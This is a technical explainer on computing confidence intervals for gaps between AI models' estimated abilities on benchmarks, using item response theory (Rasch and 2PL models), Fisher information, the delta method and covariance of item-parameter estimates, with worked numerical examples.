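# Error bars for AI benchmark comparisons based on estimated ability: the delta method and its limits

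## What is a latent ability, and what does the delta method do?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, and a grader marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). When many AI systems, here called models, take the same benchmark, their marks form a table with one row per model and one column per item. Truong and Koyejo (2026) treat such tables as the basic data of AI evaluation in their Stanford textbook, *AI Measurement Science*. Their examples include a table of 93 models by 4,751 items for BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, and one of 14 models by 812 items for WebArena, a test of web navigation. Each row in the WebArena table represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that steers its search and handles its errors.

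Most leaderboards summarise a row by its accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. A latent factor model instead summarises it by an ability, θ. This is an unobserved number that, together with a few properties of each item, accounts for the pattern of right and wrong answers. Psychologists developed these models for human exams and called the approach item response theory. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960, a fuller theory followed later that decade, and AI researchers began applying both to benchmarks in the 2010s.

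### Same accuracy, different ability

Most of the analysis uses two latent factor models. Both use the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.

Rasch model: P(right) = σ(θ − b)

Two-parameter logistic (2PL): P(right) = σ(a(θ − b))

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering the item correctly. The discrimination a, a positive number, sets how steeply that chance rises around b. The log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), are θ − b under the Rasch model and a(θ − b) under the 2PL.

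This example uses three models and four items with invented parameters. Items 1 and 2 have high discrimination (a = 1.5), and items 3 and 4 have low discrimination (a = 0.5). The Rasch column uses the same difficulties but sets every discrimination to 1.

| Model | Item 1 (b = −1, a = 1.5) | Item 2 (b = 0, a = 1.5) | Item 3 (b = 0, a = 0.5) | Item 4 (b = 1, a = 0.5) | Accuracy | Rasch θ | 2PL θ |
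|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.00 | −1.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 1.22 | 0.08 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy and the same Rasch ability, yet the 2PL puts them two units apart. The reason lies in the way the estimate arises. The maximum likelihood estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed row most probable. Under local independence (once ability and item parameters are given, answers to different items are unrelated) the probability of a row is the product of the probabilities of its entries. Write u for the mark on an item. The logarithm of that product is then

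Σ u·a(θ − b) − Σ log(1 + e^(a(θ − b))).

The marks enter only through the left-hand sum, which splits into θ·Σau and a remainder without θ. Setting the slope in θ to zero gives

Σ au = Σ a·P(θ).

The right-hand side rises steadily with θ and is the same function for every model that answers the same items. A model's ability therefore depends on its row only through Σau, the count of right answers, each weighted by its item's discrimination. That sum is 3.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 2.5 for C. Under the Rasch model every weight is 1, so the sum is the plain count, and models with equal accuracy on the same items have equal ability. Models with equal accuracy on different items can have different abilities, because P(θ) then involves different difficulties. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, gave the weighted-count result for the 2PL and noted that the weighted score "does not depend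 on the difficulty parameters".

Many readers are surprised that model A ranks first, since B solved a harder pair of items (difficulties 0 and 1, against A's −1 and 0) and C solved more items than A, and harder ones. Lacourly, San Martín and colleagues (2018), in *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order*, looked for such reversals among 63,498 students who sat one form of Chile's 2016 university admission test in mathematics. They called one student weaker than another if the first had no more right answers and, when the two students' right answers were paired from the hardest item down, the first student's item was never harder and at least once easier. Under the 2PL, 97.7% of the students outscored someone they were weaker than, and some of the people they outscored had up to twelve more right answers. Lacourly and colleagues regard this as a threat to fairness and transparency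 in an exam that decides careers.

The weighting is easier to defend for benchmarks. If strong and weak models solve an item about equally often, a right answer to it is weak evidence of ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, also found that many low-discrimination items have wrong answer keys. Equal weights are an assumption too. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) treats the sum score as a measurement model in which each item contributes equally to the estimate. That assumption often fails. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the 2PL to eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models, counting safe responses as correct. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch restriction on all eight.

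The effect also appears with real models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports two language models that both score 0.833 on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, but have estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on the harder items, which were also more discriminating. The example is not a pure case of the 2PL, because the paper's latent factor model has a third item parameter, for lucky guesses, which makes the weight of a right answer depend on difficulty as well.

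One number per model may be too few. The general form gives each model a list of K abilities and each item a matching list of K weights:

P(right) = σ(aᵀθ − b),

where aᵀθ means a₁θ₁ + … + a_Kθ_K. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, use this form. With K = 1 it is the 2PL again, except that b now stands for the product of discrimination and difficulty; with every weight equal to 1 it is the Rasch model. A single ability is the usual choice for a ranking, and a source of error when a benchmark draws on several skills.

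### A scale without a zero or a unit

Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b, and therefore every predicted probability, unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the two sets of numbers. The 2PL also allows the scale to be stretched. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, give the full family of equivalent solutions. For any shift m and any positive scale factor s, replacing θ by (θ − m)/s, b by (b − m)/s and a by s·a leaves the fitted probabilities unchanged.

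An analyst has to remove this freedom by choosing a convention, which statisticians call identifying the scale. The Rasch model needs one convention, since fixing the discrimination at 1 already sets the unit. Truong and Koyejo list the common ones: make the abilities (or the difficulties) sum to zero, set one item's difficulty to zero, or give the abilities a prior distribution centred on zero. The 2PL needs a second convention to set the unit, such as requiring the abilities to have a standard deviation of 1.

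Ratios of abilities are therefore meaningless. The two WinoGrande models at 1.2 and 0.6 could equally be placed at 2.2 and 1.6, so neither is "twice as able" as the other. This shift leaves the difference between them at 0.6, but a change of unit would alter it. Suppose the unit is set so that abilities have a standard deviation of 1 in the calibration sample, which consists of the models whose answers were used to estimate the item parameters. If very weak models join the sample and widen the spread by half, a gap of 0.6 becomes 0.4, although neither of the two models has changed. A reported gap therefore needs its normalisation stated beside it. The standard errors shrink in the same proportion as the gap, so the evidence for a difference is no weaker.

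Even then, the meaning of a gap depends on the latent factor model. Under the Rasch model, a gap of 0.6 multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.6, about 1.8, on every item. Under the 2PL, the factor is e^(0.6a), which differs from item to item. Truong and Koyejo conclude that only the Rasch model has a common unit that follows from the structure of the data, while the 2PL's unit comes from the model's assumed form. They also present the opposing view that a well-fitting 2PL scale is good enough for ranking, and that discarding items until the rest fit the Rasch model loses information.

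### Standard error, coverage and information

An estimated ability would come out somewhat differently if the study were run again. Its standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the estimate over such repetitions. If the estimates scatter roughly in a bell curve around the truth, the range

estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

is a 95% confidence interval. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value, and a calibrated 95% interval has coverage of 95%. Coverage is a property of the procedure over many repetitions. Any single interval either contains the truth or misses it, and nobody can tell which from the interval alone. The definition also leaves open what a repetition involves: fresh answers to the same items, say, or a fresh draw of items.

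Fisher information measures how much the answers reveal about an ability. Kallus and McInerney (2022), in *The Implicit Delta Method*, explain it as curvature. Plot the log-likelihood against θ: if the peak is sharp, a little noise in the data hardly moves its top, and if the peak is flat, the same noise moves it a long way. For the 2PL the curvature adds up over items,

I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P),

and, with the item parameters known, the variance of the ability estimate is about 1/I(θ), so that its standard error is about 1/√I(θ). As Hofmann and colleagues note, an item contributes most, a²/4, when its difficulty equals the model's ability. An item that a model has a 98% chance of getting right contributes 0.0196a², about a thirteenth of that maximum. A benchmark with thousands of items can therefore measure a strong model badly, if nearly all of them are easy for it. Discrimination counts by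 its square, so one item with a = 2 is worth four well-placed items with a = 1.

In the small table, model A has information of 0.73, so its standard error is 1/√0.73, or about 1.17. This formula is a large-sample approximation, and four items are far too few for it. Still, A's lead of 0.58 over C is only about half that standard error, so their surprising order could easily be due to chance.

### The delta method

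Often the quantity of interest is some function of what the analyst estimated. The delta method carries the error from the one to the other. Let x̂ be an estimate of x, and let g(x) be the quantity wanted. Close to x, the curve g hardly differs from its tangent:

g(x̂) ≈ g(x) + g′(x)(x̂ − x).

On the right-hand side only x̂ varies from one repetition to the next. Multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so

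Var(g(x̂)) ≈ g′(x)² Var(x̂).

In practice x is unknown, and the analyst evaluates the slope at x̂.

Suppose a model gets 350 of 500 items right, an accuracy of 70%. If the answers are independent and each has the same chance of being right, the variance of the accuracy is 0.7 × 0.3/500 = 0.00042, so its standard error is 0.0205. The log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The delta method multiplies the standard error of the accuracy by the slope of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1/(p(1 − p)), or 4.76 here. The standard error of the log-odds is therefore 4.76 × 0.0205 ≈ 0.098. The 95% interval for the log-odds runs from 0.656 to 1.039, which corresponds to an accuracy of 65.8% to 73.9%.

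Fisher information gives the same standard error. If all 500 items had difficulty 0, this model's Rasch ability would equal its log-odds, 0.847. The information would be 500 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 105, and the standard error would be 1/√105 ≈ 0.098.

The tangent approximates the curve well here because the curve bends little within one standard error. At one standard error above 70%, the true log-odds are 0.947 and the tangent gives 0.945. The approximation is least reliable for small benchmarks and near-perfect scores. If a model gets 49 of 50 questions right, one standard error above its 98% accuracy is 99.98%, where the true log-odds are about 8.5 but the tangent gives 4.9. If it gets all 50 right, the log-odds are infinite and the method can't be applied.

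With several estimates at once, the slope becomes the gradient ∇g, the list of slopes of g in each direction. The variance becomes the covariance matrix V, which holds the variance of each estimate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The general statement is

Var(g(x̂)) ≈ ∇gᵀ V ∇g.

For maximum likelihood estimates, V is approximately the inverse of the total Fisher information, which is now a matrix. According to Kallus and McInerney, the delta method requires that the estimates be approximately normal in large samples, that g have a gradient at the true values, and that the resulting variance be greater than zero.

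Takayama and Shimizu apply the rule to item parameters. Their software estimates the log-odds of a right answer as cθ + β, with slope c and intercept β, and works with α = log c to keep the slope positive. The difficulty is then b = −β/c. Its slope with respect to α is −b and with respect to β is −1/c, and the general statement becomes

Var(b̂) ≈ b²Var(α̂) + Var(β̂)/c² + (2b/c)Cov(α̂, β̂).

The same answers produce both α̂ and β̂, so their errors are generally correlated. Leaving out the last term, which contains their covariance, can make the standard error too large or too small. Omitting the covariance can cause the same problem when g is the difference between two models' abilities.

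### What sorting throws away

A leaderboard ranks models by a single estimate for each. Li and colleagues report that, among more than 3,000 models, between 23% and 31% moved by over ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Ten places is a small move among so many models. If 3,000 abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 120 models fall within an interval of 0.1 near the middle. Li and colleagues' strictest adaptive tests stop once the standard error has fallen to 0.1, so an error of ordinary size could move a model near the middle past a hundred others. The abilities used in the ranking comparison were estimated from whole item banks and should have smaller errors. Ability rankings also seem more stable than accuracy rankings, since those from two random halves of WinoGrande correlated at 0.981 by ability and 0.943 by accuracy. But a correlation across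 all the models does not show whether the model in 40th place is better than the one in 41st.

To judge a gap between two models, a reader needs an error bar for that comparison, but Jo and Wilson observe that most evaluations do not try to quantify the full range of uncertainty in their results. A leaderboard that only ranks models omits even the errors an evaluator has computed. A gap of 0.6 and a gap of 0.01, each with a standard error of 0.1, both appear as a difference of one place.

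## How is an interval for the difference between two models computed?

The 95% interval for the gap between two models, A and B, is

(θ̂_A − θ̂_B) ± 1.96 × SE(θ̂_A − θ̂_B),

where hats mark estimates and SE stands for standard error. Nearly all the work goes into the standard error. It has to cover the luck in A's answers, the luck in B's answers, and the errors in the item parameters, which are themselves estimates. The calculation is easiest to follow with the item parameters known at first.

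### One ability, known items

Let y_j be a model's mark on item j (the u of the weighted count), and let P_j(θ) be the probability of a right answer that the 2PL assigns at ability θ. The weighted-count rule says that the ability estimate solves

S(θ) = Σ a_j(y_j − P_j(θ)) = 0.

Statisticians call S the score function, which is unrelated to a benchmark score. Each term of S is the item's discrimination times a residual, the mark minus its expected value. At the true ability, S is rarely exactly zero, because some answers turn out better or worse than expected. The estimate θ̂ is the ability at which S equals zero.

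Close to the true θ, a tangent can stand in for S. Its slope is −Σ a_j²P_j(1 − P_j), which is −I(θ), so

0 = S(θ̂) ≈ S(θ) − I(θ)(θ̂ − θ), and therefore θ̂ − θ ≈ S(θ)/I(θ).

The error in the ability is the accumulated luck divided by the information. A mark with probability P of being 1 has variance P(1 − P), and under local independence the variances add up, so Var(S(θ)) = Σ a_j²P_j(1 − P_j) = I(θ). Division by I(θ)² gives the familiar result,

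Var(θ̂) ≈ I(θ)/I(θ)² = 1/I(θ).

The information in this derivation is the curvature of the log-likelihood in the denominator and the variance of the weighted answers in the numerator. These are equal only if the latent factor model is right about how much the answers vary. Cheng and Yuan (2010), in *The Impact of Fallible Item Parameter Estimates on Latent Trait Recovery*, estimate the numerator from the observed squared residuals, Σ a_j²(y_j − P_j)², and keep the curvature in the denominator. The result is the simplest case of a sandwich covariance, in which the numerator estimate is multiplied on both sides by the inverse curvature.

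The multiplier 1.96 also requires the error to be roughly normally distributed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, proved that the uncertainty about an ability approaches a normal distribution as the number of items grows, for fixed item parameters. Their latent factor model uses the normal curve in place of the logistic function and gives the abilities a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. This prior adds 1 to the information if the analyst uses only the marks, and more if the analyst also uses the length of each model's written reasoning, which is correlated with ability. The addition hardly matters on a long benchmark, but it does on AIME24, one of their mathematics benchmarks, which has 30 questions, because thirty items with a = 1 supply at most 7.5 units of information under the 2PL.

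### The covariance of everything

Put all the estimates into one long list x̂, with the N abilities first and the item parameters after them, and let V be its covariance matrix. Let c be a list of the same length with 1 in A's place, −1 in B's place and 0 everywhere else. Then cᵀx̂ is the estimated gap, and the general delta-method statement becomes

Var(θ̂_A − θ̂_B) = cᵀVc = V_AA + V_BB − 2V_AB.

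Such a difference, which statisticians call a contrast, is a linear function of the estimates, so the delta method adds no error at this step and any approximation is in V.

The covariance V_AB can be far from zero even when the answers of A and B are independent, because abilities have no natural zero. Suppose models A, B and C take the same Rasch items, and their answers give each ability an independent error with variance v. The difference between A and B then has variance 2v. If an analyst sets C's ability to zero, A and B are measured relative to C, so each has a reported variance of 2v. Their covariance is v, since both estimates contain C's error. The formula therefore gives the correct variance, 2v + 2v − 2v = 2v. Leaving out the covariance gives 4v, which makes the standard error 41% too large.

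If the analyst instead makes the three abilities sum to zero, each has a variance of 2v/3 and each pair has a covariance of −v/3. The formula again gives 2v, but adding the reported variances now gives 4v/3, which makes the standard error 18% too small. Such reference points are common. *Which Standard Error?*, a note on Rasch measurement, includes a "reference item" standard error among the three kinds that analysts usually report. A reader with only the separate standard errors needs to know which convention produced them.

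### Adding the error in the items

Suppose a laboratory calibrates a benchmark on 100 older models and then uses the estimated item parameters to score two new ones, A and B. Collect the item parameters in a list γ. A's estimated ability is now a function of γ. No explicit formula gives this function, but the equation S_A(θ̂_A, γ) = 0 defines it, and implicit differentiation finds its slope. If γ changes slightly, θ̂_A has to move by just enough to keep S_A at zero:

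−I_A·g_A + ∂S_A/∂γ = 0, and therefore g_A = (∂S_A/∂γ)/I_A.

The vector g_A is the sensitivity of A's ability estimate to the item parameters. It has one entry for each parameter, which gives the change in ability per unit of change in that parameter. Under the 2PL the entries for item j are

- for the difficulty b_j: a_j²P_j(1 − P_j)/I_A
- for the discrimination a_j: [(y_j − P_j) − a_j(θ_A − b_j)P_j(1 − P_j)]/I_A.

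The entry for a difficulty is the item's share of the total information about A. These shares add up to 1, so if every difficulty estimate is 0.5 too high, the estimate of A's ability is also 0.5 too high. The entry for a discrimination contains the residual y_j − P_j, which averages out over many items, and Cheng and Yuan's large-sample formula keeps only the entry's expected value. This value is zero when the item's difficulty equals A's ability and negative when the difficulty is lower.

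Different items are informative about models of different ability, so an error in the calibrated item difficulties can shift two models' ability estimates by different amounts. Suppose half the items on a Rasch benchmark have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 2, and model A has ability 0 and model B has ability 2. The easier half provides 70% of the information about A but only 30% of the information about B. If the calibration overestimates the difficulty of those items by 0.5, A's estimated ability is about 0.35 too high and B's is about 0.15 too high, so B's estimated lead shrinks by 0.20. An equal error in all the difficulties would have left the lead unchanged.

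A's total error is now S_A/I_A + g_Aᵀ(γ̂ − γ), and B's has the same form. Subtracting one from the other gives

error in the gap ≈ S_A/I_A − S_B/I_B + (g_A − g_B)ᵀ(γ̂ − γ).

A's answers, B's answers and the calibration sample's answers are separate data. If they are independent, their variances add up:

Var(θ̂_A − θ̂_B) ≈ 1/I_A + 1/I_B + (g_A − g_B)ᵀV_item(g_A − g_B).

V_item is the part of V for the item parameters. The size of the item-error term depends heavily on how many models were used to calibrate the benchmark.

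Cheng and Yuan worked out this expansion for one test taker, where the variance is 1/I + gᵀV_item g. Their corrected standard error is right for a single model. But adding the variances for two models doesn't give the variance of their difference, because the same item errors affect both ability estimates. The sum leaves out −2g_AᵀV_item g_B, the term through which shared errors cancel.

The calculation also needs information that most item banks don't contain. V_item includes the covariances between different items as well as those between the two parameters of one item. Cheng and Yuan urged those who publish item parameters to publish the variances and covariances too, and noted that BILOG-MG, the program they used for calibration, supplied them only within items. A list of estimated difficulties and discriminations isn't enough to compute the item-error term. *Standard errors of estimated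 latent variable scores with estimated structural parameters* gives a concise formula for a single ability that requires no resampling, but its validity depends on large numbers of both items and test takers. Benchmarks usually have plenty of items, but models, which are the test takers here, are often scarcer.

### When A and B helped to calibrate the items

An analyst who fits a whole leaderboard at once uses A's answers twice. If A gets a hard item right by luck, A's ability goes up, and the item also looks a little easier than it is, which changes the estimates of every model that took it. The errors S_A and γ̂ − γ are then correlated. Cheng and Yuan point out that the variance of an ability needs an additional covariance term in this case. For a gap, the term is

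2(g_A − g_B)ᵀ[Cov(γ̂, S_A)/I_A − Cov(γ̂, S_B)/I_B],

and it can be positive or negative. In a calibration sample of 1,000 models, one model has little influence on any item. In the WebArena table, with its 14 models, each one supplies a fourteenth of the answers to every item. It is simpler to estimate V for all the abilities and item parameters together, since cᵀVc then includes the covariances automatically.

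Takayama and Shimizu provide such a joint estimate for the 2PL. Their method accepts ordinary right-or-wrong marks and also probabilities, meaning the probability that a language model assigns to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. With log-odds η = c_jθ_i + β_j for model i and item j (the subscript distinguishes the slope c_j from the contrast c), they minimise

L = Σ [W log(1 + e^η) − Yη].

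The sum runs over all pairs of a model and an item. W is the number of responses recorded for the pair, and Y is their sum. When responses are marked right or wrong, L is the negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The algorithm updates the abilities with the item parameters fixed, then updates the item parameters with the abilities fixed, and then rescales the results to the chosen convention. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Because L can have more than one local minimum, the estimates may not settle on the best solution.

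For probabilities, L is only a working criterion. The approach assumes that a probability and a mark have the same expected value on the 2PL curve, but not the same variance. If an answer is right 70% of the time, its mark has a variance of 0.21, whereas a reported probability that stays near 0.70 may have a variance close to zero. The curvature of L then no longer matches the variance of the data, and the inverse curvature gives the wrong variance for the estimates, so Takayama and Shimizu use a sandwich covariance.

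They first compute H, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which is the many-parameter version of curvature. The usual next step would be to invert H, but it has no inverse. Shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves L unchanged, so L is flat in two directions. The normalisation constraints remove this freedom. Let C be the matrix of slopes of the constraints, and divide the table of answers into K groups, called clusters. Let s_k be the contribution of cluster k to the score function of all the parameters. For each cluster, Takayama and Shimizu solve

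H·u_k + Cᵀλ_k = s_k and C·u_k = 0.

The solution u_k approximates how far that cluster's answers moved each estimate. The condition C·u_k = 0 keeps the movement consistent with the chosen convention, and the multipliers λ_k are a by-product. The estimated covariance matrix is then

V = K/(K − 1) · Σ u_k u_kᵀ.

The constraints give a group of reference models a mean ability of 0 and a mean squared ability of 1. This convention affects both the size of the gap between two models and its standard error. With only two reference models, the abilities would have to be exactly 1 and −1, so the gap of 2 would have a standard error of zero whatever the data were, and all the uncertainty would appear in the discriminations. With hundreds of reference models, a single pair has little influence on the unit of the scale.

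The choice of clusters determines which answers may depend on one another. For errors in the item parameters, Takayama and Shimizu treat each model's whole row as a cluster. For errors in the abilities, a cluster is a whole item column, which contains every model's answer to that item. Answers within a column may depend on each other, but different columns must be independent. This arrangement suits comparisons, because A's and B's answers to an item stay together. With known item parameters, column j moves the estimated gap by

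a_j(y_Aj − P_Aj)/I_A − a_j(y_Bj − P_Bj)/I_B.

If A and B fail on the same items more often than their abilities and the item parameters predict, the two parts largely cancel in each column. V_AB is then positive, and the gap has a smaller standard error.

The last step is to convert the item parameters back to their usual form. Takayama and Shimizu estimate α_j = log c_j and define the discrimination by c_j = 1.702a_j. The factor 1.702 is customary and brings the logistic curve close to the normal curve. It makes their discriminations smaller than those of the 2PL as written earlier. Since a_j = e^(α_j)/1.702, its slope with respect to α_j is a_j itself, and the delta method gives

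SE(â_j) = â_j · SE(α̂_j).

A standard error of 0.1 in the log slope therefore means a standard error of 10% in the discrimination. The standard error of the difficulty, b_j = −β_j/c_j, comes from the three-term formula that introduced the delta method for item parameters. This formula divides the variance of β̂_j by c_j², so the difficulty of an item that barely discriminates can have a very large standard error even when the fitted curve is stable. The abilities need no conversion.

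### An example: 72% against 70%

Suppose A answers 72% of 500 items correctly and B answers 70%, as the model in the first delta-method example did. All the items again have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, so each model's ability is its log-odds of answering an item correctly.

| | Accuracy | Ability | Information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 0.944 | 500 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 100.8 | 0.00992 |
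| Model B | 70% | 0.847 | 500 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 105.0 | 0.00952 |
| A − B | 2 points | 0.097 | | 0.01944 |

The item-error term is zero here. Every item supplies 1/500 of the information about each model, so g_A = g_B under the Rasch model, and errors in the difficulties cancel. The standard error of the gap is √0.01944 = 0.139, and the 95% interval is 0.097 ± 0.273, or −0.18 to 0.37. The data are compatible with a clear lead for A or a smaller lead for B.

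A confidence interval does not by itself give the probability that A is the better model. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that this probability also requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before the data came in. With a flat prior, which treats all gaps as equally plausible, the true gap follows a bell curve centred on 0.097 with a standard deviation of 0.139. About 24% of that curve lies below zero, so there is about a 24% chance that B is the better model. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise that chance to 34%.

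Here the gap divided by its standard error, z, is 0.70, and a 95% interval excludes zero only when z exceeds 1.96 in absolute value. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so the same gap would reach z = 1.96 with about 3,950 items. But if the true gap is 0.097, a new benchmark of that size would have only about an even chance of producing an interval that excludes zero, because the estimated gap would fall below 0.097 about half the time. An 80% chance would take about 8,100 items.

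A benchmark can have high reliability and still be unable to rank two particular models, because reliability compares measurement error with the spread of abilities in the whole sample. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the 500-item benchmark has a reliability of about 0.99, yet it cannot rank A and B. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, argues that measurement error becomes vanishingly small on sufficiently long tests, and that reliability is therefore generally not a concern for benchmarks. But the error shrinks slowly as a test gets longer. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, two models near 70% would still need to be about 1.1 points apart to be told apart, on the same assumptions.

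Most readers find a gap in accuracy easier to judge than a gap in log-odds, and the delta method converts one into the other. Accuracy in this example is σ(θ), whose slope is p(1 − p): 0.2016 for A and 0.21 for B. The difference in accuracy therefore has variance

0.2016² × 0.00992 + 0.21² × 0.00952 = 0.000823,

and a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. The interval around the 2-point lead runs from −3.6 to 7.6 points. The textbook formula for two independent proportions gives the same standard error, because ability is only a relabelling of accuracy when all the items are alike.

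On a benchmark with varied items, a model's expected accuracy is the average of P_j(θ) over the items, and its slope in θ is the average of a_jP_j(1 − P_j). Expected accuracy also depends directly on the item parameters, so the gradient of the difference must include entries for them as well as for the two abilities, and the analyst needs the full matrix V.

All these figures depend on the assumption that A's and B's answers to the same item are independent, given ability and difficulty. Suppose instead that both models solved 320 items, both failed 110, A alone solved 40 and B alone solved 30. The accuracies are still 72% and 70%, but under independence we would expect only about 252 shared successes. With the item parameters fixed at their known values, clustering by item column gives a standard error of 0.081 instead of 0.139, and an interval from −0.06 to 0.26. This interval is much narrower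 but still includes zero, so the order of the models remains uncertain.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Calling two models tied whenever their separate intervals overlap is not always a reliable substitute for calculating an interval for the difference. It happens to give the right answer for A and B, whose intervals (0.75 to 1.14 and 0.66 to 1.04) overlap widely.

If A instead scores 77%, with B still at 70% and the answers again independent, A's interval runs from 1.00 to 1.42 and B's from 0.66 to 1.04, so they still overlap. But the gap is 0.361 with a standard error of 0.144, which gives a z of 2.5 and an interval for the gap of 0.08 to 0.64. That interval excludes zero, so someone using the overlap rule would miss a fairly clear difference.

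The rule fails because it adds standard errors, whereas independent errors add as variances. Two separate 95% intervals are disjoint only if

gap > 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B),

while the interval for the gap excludes zero if

gap > 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

If both standard errors are 0.1, the threshold is 0.39 under the overlap rule and 0.28 in the direct comparison, so a gap between those two values counts as a difference only in the direct comparison. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives an example with unequal errors, in which the intervals (1.04, 4.96) and (4.16, 19.84) overlap but the test for a difference yields P = 0.03.

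In a simulation in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, which repeatedly drew samples from populations with the same mean, pairs of 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5% of 10,000 repetitions. The no-overlap rule therefore raised a false alarm about 0.5% of the time, rather than the 5% a reader would expect. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to a 5% test, so some charts could use them. However, the match depends on the errors being independent and similar in size, and an 84% interval is too narrow for reporting the uncertainty in a single model's result.

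Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models from users' votes, uses the overlap rule to compute a model's "rank spread", the range from its best to its worst possible rank. A rival counts as certainly better only if the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of the model's own. This caution has some value when there are many pairs to compare, but the amount of caution results from requiring that the intervals not overlap, rather than from a chosen error rate.

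If two models' intervals don't overlap, we can conclude that the models differ, at least at the 5% level for one comparison, because the standard error of the gap can never exceed SE_A + SE_B. If the estimates are independent and one model's interval contains the other's point estimate, the difference is not significant at the 5% level. This second rule can fail when the models share successes and failures. In the example with 320 shared successes, the gap had a standard error of 0.081, less than that of either ability alone. A gap of 0.18 would then give z = 2.2, even though each model's interval would contain the other's estimate.

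## What is lost when the item parameters are treated as known?

Current methods for scoring a new model often leave out the error in the item parameters. Hofmann and colleagues treat the difficulties and discriminations as fixed once they have calibrated a benchmark, and Li and colleagues compute each standard error from the Fisher information alone. Depending on the situation, the resulting standard error can be exactly right or too small by a factor of two or more, so the usual objection that these rankings look more certain than they are is only sometimes correct.

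To see what an understated standard error does to coverage, let k be the true standard error divided by the reported one. The reported interval extends 1.96 reported standard errors to each side, which is only 1.96/k true ones. If the estimate is unbiased and roughly normal, then

coverage = 2Φ(1.96/k) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Coverage falls slowly at first. It is 92% for k = 1.1, 88% for k = 1.25 and 67% for k = 2. For two equally able models, the rest is the rate of false alarms, so k = 1.25 raises that rate from 5% to 12%, and k = 2 raises it to 33%.

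### Rasch abilities on the same items

Suppose A and B have the same ability, answer the same items and were not used to calibrate them. Under the Rasch model, each item then supplies the same share of the information about A as about B, so the item-error term is zero, even if the items were calibrated on only a handful of models.

The comparison of 72% with 70% on 500 items shows why. If the two models' answers are independent, we expect A alone to solve 108 items and B alone to solve 98. When two models are equally able, an item that only one of them solves is equally likely to be solved by A or B, whether it is easy or hard. The difference between the two counts therefore has a standard deviation of √206, or 14.4, and a difference of 10 gives z = 10/14.4 = 0.70. The ability estimates gave the same z, although this calculation does not use the item difficulties.

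Errors in the difficulties also can't reverse the order of two Rasch abilities, because the model with more right answers on the same items always gets the higher estimate. They can only change the size of the gap between models of different ability. In the earlier example with difficulties of 0 and 2, an error shared by the easier items narrowed B's lead. Independent errors have a much smaller effect. With 500 such items calibrated on 50 models whose abilities follow a standard normal distribution, they add less than 1% to the variance of the gap, even though the two models are two units apart.

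The loss is slightly larger for a single Rasch ability. *The Variance of Rasch Ability Estimates from Partially-Known Item Parameters* (Mislevy, 1992) derives an approximation in which the added variance is inversely proportional to both the number of items and the size of the calibration sample. With standard normal abilities and difficulties, the variance of the ability estimate for an average test taker is 5.7% higher after a calibration on 50 people and 2.8% higher after one on 100. The standard error rises by less than 3% and less than 1.5%, respectively. These percentages are the same for 10 items as for 160, because the variance from the answers is also inversely proportional to the number of items.

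Even these small figures overstate the effect on a comparison. More than half of Mislevy's increase comes from estimation error making the difficulties look more spread out than they are, which stretches the ability scale. Stretching the scale multiplies the gap between two models and its standard error by the same factor, so the evidence for a difference doesn't change.

### 2PL abilities on the same items

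Under the 2PL, errors in the discriminations put the wrong weights into the count of right answers. The sensitivity of an ability to a discrimination was [(y − P) − a(θ − b)P(1 − P)]/I. If A and B are equally able and answer the same items, the second part of this expression is the same for both and cancels, as do the entries for the difficulties. What remains is

error in the gap from the item parameters ≈ Σ (y_A − y_B)(â − a)/I,

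with one term for each item. Items that both models solved or both failed drop out. Each item that only one of them solved contributes the error in its weight.

Two equally able models with independent answers disagree on an item with probability 2P(1 − P). If the errors in the discriminations are independent across items, their variances add up:

added variance = 2 Σ P(1 − P)Var(â)/I².

With known item parameters, the variance of the gap is 2/I, which equals 2 Σ a²P(1 − P)/I². Dividing the added variance by this gives the proportional increase,

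Σ w·Var(â)/a², with w = a²P(1 − P)/I.

The weights w are the items' shares of the information, so they add up to 1. The variance of the gap therefore grows by a weighted average of the squared relative errors of the discriminations.

This term is easy to miss because the expected values in Cheng and Yuan's large-sample formula are identical for two equally able models. An analyst who used them would conclude that item error has no effect on the gap. The version that Cheng and Yuan recommend for practice keeps the term because it uses the observed residuals.

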